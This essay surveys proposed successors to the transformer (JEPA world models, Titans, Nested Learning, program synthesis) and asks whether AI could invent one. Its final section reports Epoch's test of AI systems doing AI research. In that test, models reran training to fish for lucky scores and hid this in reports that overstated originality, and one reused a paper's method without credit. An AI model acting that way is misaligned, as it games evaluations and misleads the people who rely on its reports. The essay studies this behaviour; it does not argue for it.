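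蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 study that supports LeCun's view. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi journeys. The model could give sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. It had apparently learned common sequences of turns without learning an accurate map of the streets.

This shows that a network can predict well without a good world model. It is weaker evidence about the largest models, because that network was trained only on directions. Astra wrote a compact model of each ARC-AGI-3 game as it played, although those games are far simpler than a kitchen. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 also quotes, thinks "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks. She also thinks nobody has established what such a model should represent or whether it would produce general intelligence.

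### How the architecture works

LeCun's proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a network is given a video of a car driving past a tree in the wind. Predicting the next frame exactly would require predicting the position of every leaf, which is impossible and of no use to a driver. A JEPA predicts an abstract description of the next frame, which can omit the leaves.

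It has three main parts. An encoder, E, turns what the network can see, x, into a vector called an embedding. A second encoder, E′, does the same for the part the network has to predict, y. A predictor, P, then tries to work out the second embedding from the first. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and the target:

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E′(y)‖

Here a is any extra information the predictor receives, such as the movement a robot is about to make.

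A network can achieve a perfect loss under this formula without learning anything. If both encoders turn every image into a row of zeros, the predictor only has to output zeros. Researchers call this collapse. A common remedy is to make E′ a slowly changing copy of E, for example by moving it 0.1% of the way toward E at each step, without ever adjusting E′ directly to reduce the loss. This works fairly well, but it makes training delicate. French Tech Journal, which follows AMI closely, calls such systems "notoriously fragile".

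Once trained, the network can plan. It encodes the current camera image and a picture of the goal, uses the predictor to estimate the results of many possible sequences of movements, and chooses the sequence whose predicted embedding is closest to the goal's. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

### V-JEPA 2 and the work of 2026

Meta tested this on robots with V-JEPA 2, which it released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there. The encoder, with about a billion parameters, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Meta then trained a predictor on only 62 hours of video of a robot arm and data on the arm's movements. In two laboratories that had supplied none of this data, the system picked up unfamiliar objects and moved them in 65% to 80% of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with about four minutes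 for a rival model that generated video.

Working in a new laboratory without further training is a real achievement, especially with only 62 hours of data. But the tasks were short, and for picking up and placing an object, the researchers gave the robot pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the final goal, so it had less to plan. The result shows that a JEPA can predict some physical outcomes, but not that a language model of similar size would fail to do so with the same video and robot data.

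LeCun's group simplified training in March 2026 with LeWorldModel, which learns directly from pixels using two loss terms, one for prediction and one that keeps the embeddings spread out so that they can't collapse. The model has only about 15 million parameters. French Tech Journal reports that it plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large pretrained models and competes with much bigger systems. Tech Times reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in late May offered a proof in support of JEPA's aim, but also showed that current models are still brittle.

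Later projects address two gaps, H-JEPA by planning over more than one timescale and RoboJEPA by covering robots with different bodies. RoboJEPA claims the first scaling law for world models of this kind, according to French Tech Journal (2026). A reliable scaling law could show whether the approach improves predictably with more data and computation, as language models have.

AMI has shown less than its funding might suggest. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice president of world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products. The company had explored, with partners, manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

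LeCun's proposal also departs less from the transformer than the dispute suggests, because the encoder and predictor in V-JEPA 2 are transformers. JEPA changes what the network predicts and how it uses the predictions, so its success would be evidence against training on text alone but little evidence about attention layers. A future general-purpose model could include a JEPA as one of its training objectives.

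### Titans, a memory that learns while it reads

The second missing ability is continual learning. A transformer's parameters stay fixed once training ends, and whatever it learns from a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks's definition of AGI reflects the same weakness.

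Google researchers had begun working on this with an earlier design. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a model a long-term memory that is itself a small neural network, M. For each token the model computes a key k and a value v, as an attention layer does. It then checks how well the memory already predicts the value from the key, using the error

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

and adjusts M's parameters to reduce it. This is ordinary training by gradient descent, except that it happens while someone is using the model. The larger the gradient ∇ℓ, the more surprising the token, and the more the memory changes:

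U(t) = η·U(t−1) − θ·∇ℓ(t)

M(t) = (1 − α)·M(t−1) + U(t)

U is the current change to the memory. θ sets how strongly the new token affects that change, η sets how much of the previous change carries over, and α sets how quickly old contents fade. The model sets θ, η and α for each token. Part of the previous change carries over because the tokens after a surprising event may matter even if they are not surprising themselves.

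For example, a memory could hold a single number m, which it returns for the key 1. m starts at 0, and a token arrives that pairs this key with the value 4. With θ = ¼, η = ½ and no fading, the gradient is 2·(0 − 4) = −8, so m rises by 2. If the same pair appears again, the gradient is −4, which adds 1 to m. Half the previous change carries over and adds another 1, so m reaches 4. Without the carry-over, it would reach 3.

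If M is a plain grid of numbers and η is zero, these equations are nearly the same as Gated DeltaNet's. Titans is therefore a recurrent layer with a more flexible memory. The full design also uses attention over a limited window, which makes it a hybrid model. *Decision Titan* (2026) summarises three ways to combine the memory with attention. The memory can provide extra context for attention, run alongside attention and scale its output, or form a separate layer.

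Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans works on contexts of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, says the results were difficult to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

A more serious limitation, which Google's own *Nested Learning* paper points out, is that what such a memory learns "does not persist once the current context is removed". Titans can remember the beginning of a very long document, but by itself it will not remember what a user taught it in an earlier session.

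### Nested Learning and Hope

*Nested Learning* proposes to fill the gap between a memory that changes with every token and parameters that never change. It replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of smaller networks that update at different rates. A network with interval C accumulates the gradients from the last C tokens and then makes one change:

θ ← θ − Σ η(t)·∇L(t), summed over the last C tokens

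If the three networks updated every 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, they would have changed 19 times, four times and once after 10,000 tokens. The fastest network adapts and forgets quickly. When it overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold that knowledge, and the design allows it to be passed back to the fast network. An ordinary transformer is the special case in which the feed-forward layers never update after training.

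The full design, called Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also learns how to compute its own keys, values and learning rates. A variant called Hope-Attention keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward layers. Behrouz and colleagues trained models with 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The first two columns of scores in the table are averages over tests of language and common sense. The last column shows scores on a test of finding the right entry among many similar ones in a text of 16,000 tokens. The Titans model in the table uses the memory without attention.

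| Model | Average, 760 million | Average, 1.3 billion | Finding one entry among many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1 | 53.4 | 61.4 |
| Samba, a hybrid model | 51.5 | 54.5 | Not listed |
| Titans | 51.7 | 56.8 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 52.3 | 58.0 | 14.8 |
| Hope-Attention | Not listed | Not listed | 60.8 |

Hope's lead over the transformer more than doubled from the smaller size to the larger, which is encouraging, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The transformer did better in the last column, as it usually does against models that give up attention. It was also well ahead on a test of extracting facts from regulatory documents, by 67.3 to 41.9.

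Hope did better at state tracking. It scored 100% on tests such as deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where the transformer scored 46.4% on one set of strings and zero on the other. An LSTM also scored 100%, but unlike Hope, it can't train on a whole sequence in parallel. State tracking is a new ability in the strict sense, at least within a single pass, though other recurrent layers have it too and a transformer can get round the problem by writing out its steps.

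To test continual learning, which none of these scores measures, Behrouz and colleagues adapted two existing transformers, Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They gave the feed-forward layers the new update schedule and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one set of tests, the models had to learn new categories over time, such as the 77 kinds of question that a bank's customers ask. The adapted models were more accurate than the ordinary ones and two other methods designed for this problem.

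The most interesting test involved learning to translate from Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. The ordinary model coped with learning one of them from material in its context, but did much worse when it had to learn both in sequence. With three additional levels of memory, a model learning both in sequence almost matched the ordinary model's performance on each language separately. In this case, a long context was not a substitute for updating the network, although the test used Llama 3, a small and fairly old model by the standards of late 2026.

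Learning two languages in sequence is still far from learning on the job for a year. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as Kimi K3, and nobody has shown that the method avoids forgetting at Kimi K3's size or over months of use. Behrouz and colleagues converted an existing transformer and did not have to start again, so if the method scales, it may become another addition to the transformer, as the progress reading predicts.

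### Notes, long contexts and frequent retraining

People who think the present paradigm is enough, such as Brockman, reply to the amnesia argument that a model can write things down. A coding agent can save a file of lessons about a project and read it the next day. The file can include working programs as well as facts, so notes can preserve some kinds of skill. Keeping more in the context also helps, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

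This reply covers much ordinary office work, but not skills like carpentry, which people learn mostly through practice and for which written advice is a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test of this kind of learning in July, based on the complex board game Earthborne Rangers, and the first results suggested that AI struggled to learn from its own attempts. Similarly, in an interview that Stellar Moments summarises, Tworek says that models that fail at a task become "hopeless pretty quickly" because failure doesn't change what they know. Both judgements predate GPT-6 Astra, so the weakness may have shrunk since.

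A company can also keep training the model after release, but new training tends to damage old abilities. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, found this when teaching a model the contents of internal company documents. Lu then restored most of the lost behaviour, without changing the architecture, by training the model on its own answers, which a teacher model graded token by token.

It is unclear how many times this can work. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the question with three researchers in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), which 张 summarises in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said that models begin to lose general abilities after several hundred small updates, even with Lu's kind of training. Reinforcement learning does less damage but adds little new knowledge.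 Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, thought that any one model eventually stops benefiting from further training, which is why companies keep starting afresh.

All three expected the gap between releases to shrink from months to weeks, then days and finally hours, which would effectively solve the problem. The coding company Cursor already evaluates a new version of its Composer model every five hours and deploys it if it has improved. Such frequent releases would give everyone a model that learns from its users as a group, but they would not give a single company an assistant that gradually learns about its business, which is the case in which O'Neill found forgetting.

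Continual learning is therefore the critics' strongest example of a missing ability. Current models are weak at it, and notes and long contexts only partly compensate. It is still unclear whether fixing this requires a new architecture, a new training method or just more frequent training.

### Ndea and Core Automation

Ndea, the company Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in early 2025, is pursuing program synthesis. This method is meant to supply the ability he finds missing, which is inventing a new procedure from a few examples. It searches for a short program that turns every example input into the right output. With 100 basic operations, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible five-step programs. A neural network that narrowed each step to five likely operations would leave 5⁵, or 3,125, which a computer can check almost instantly.

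The evidence that language models lacked this ability came mainly from the ARC puzzles, which they have since largely solved. Public results for program search come mostly from other groups, and they are now hard to use as an argument for a separate design because language models also propose programs, run them on the examples and correct them. Astra did this when it wrote its own tools for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Chollet could reply that language models need enormous amounts of training to do this and that a better learner would not, but that claim about efficiency needs a system that demonstrates it.

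Tworek's laboratory, Core Automation, is more ambitious and has shown less. He left OpenAI in January 2026, saying that he could no longer do this kind of fundamental research there. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company wants to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than transformers. Its systems would keep learning from experience after release. Sacra's *Core Automation* (2026) notes that the company had no public product in May, and Axios (2026) reported that in August it was seeking up to $500 million. Tworek's change of mind deserves some weight because he has worked on the existing methods, but investors' interest shows only that they think he might be right.

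### Whether AI could find the replacement itself

Core Automation plans to automate its own research first. If that works, today's transformer-based systems could invent their own successor. The transformer might then lead to AGI within a few years, even if it cannot become AGI itself.

O'Neill described the opposite possibility to Patel: progress might stall because existing methods run out before AGI and existing AI is not good enough to invent new ones. He distinguished research with a clear measure of success from open-ended research, where nobody can state the goal in advance. His example of open-ended research was the decision to train a network to predict the next word of huge amounts of text, while DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games.

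*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, directly tests part of this question. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. Neither had internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had published too recently for either model to have seen.

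That method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses information that reinforcement learning normally wastes. When a model writes a program that crashes, it normally receives a single score for the whole attempt, which doesn't indicate where the mistake was, even though the computer also produced an error message. The method shows the model this message and measures how it would have changed the model's choice of each token. The differences serve as a detailed correction, with no need for a stronger teacher.

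Neither AI system found anything comparable. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. After Epoch corrected for this and left out improper gains, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their reports, the models mostly hid this and made their methods sound more original than they were.

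Newer models did better, though they had an advantage. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the paper, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the text. So the models had difficulty carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

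The test covers a single invention, and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. Most human ideas for improving training fail as well, so a typical research team with the same 3,000 hours might also have fallen far short. But a new training method is a smaller step than a replacement for the transformer, and Epoch told the models what to improve and how it would measure success.

Other evidence fits O'Neill's distinction. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 improved on the best known solution to a small contest scored by a single number, the time taken to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. But when agents in a Princeton project called CRUX wrote papers on open-ended research questions, the human researchers who had worked on the same questions rejected the papers. AI as Normal Technology attributes such failures to a lack of creativity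 and judgement, but says more targeted training might help.

Owen and Bye also note that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. No system has yet come close to finding a replacement for the transformer, so anyone who expects AI to find one is relying on that improvement continuing. A useful next test would be to repeat Epoch's experiment with a paper that Astra has not seen, and then with one that introduces a new architecture.
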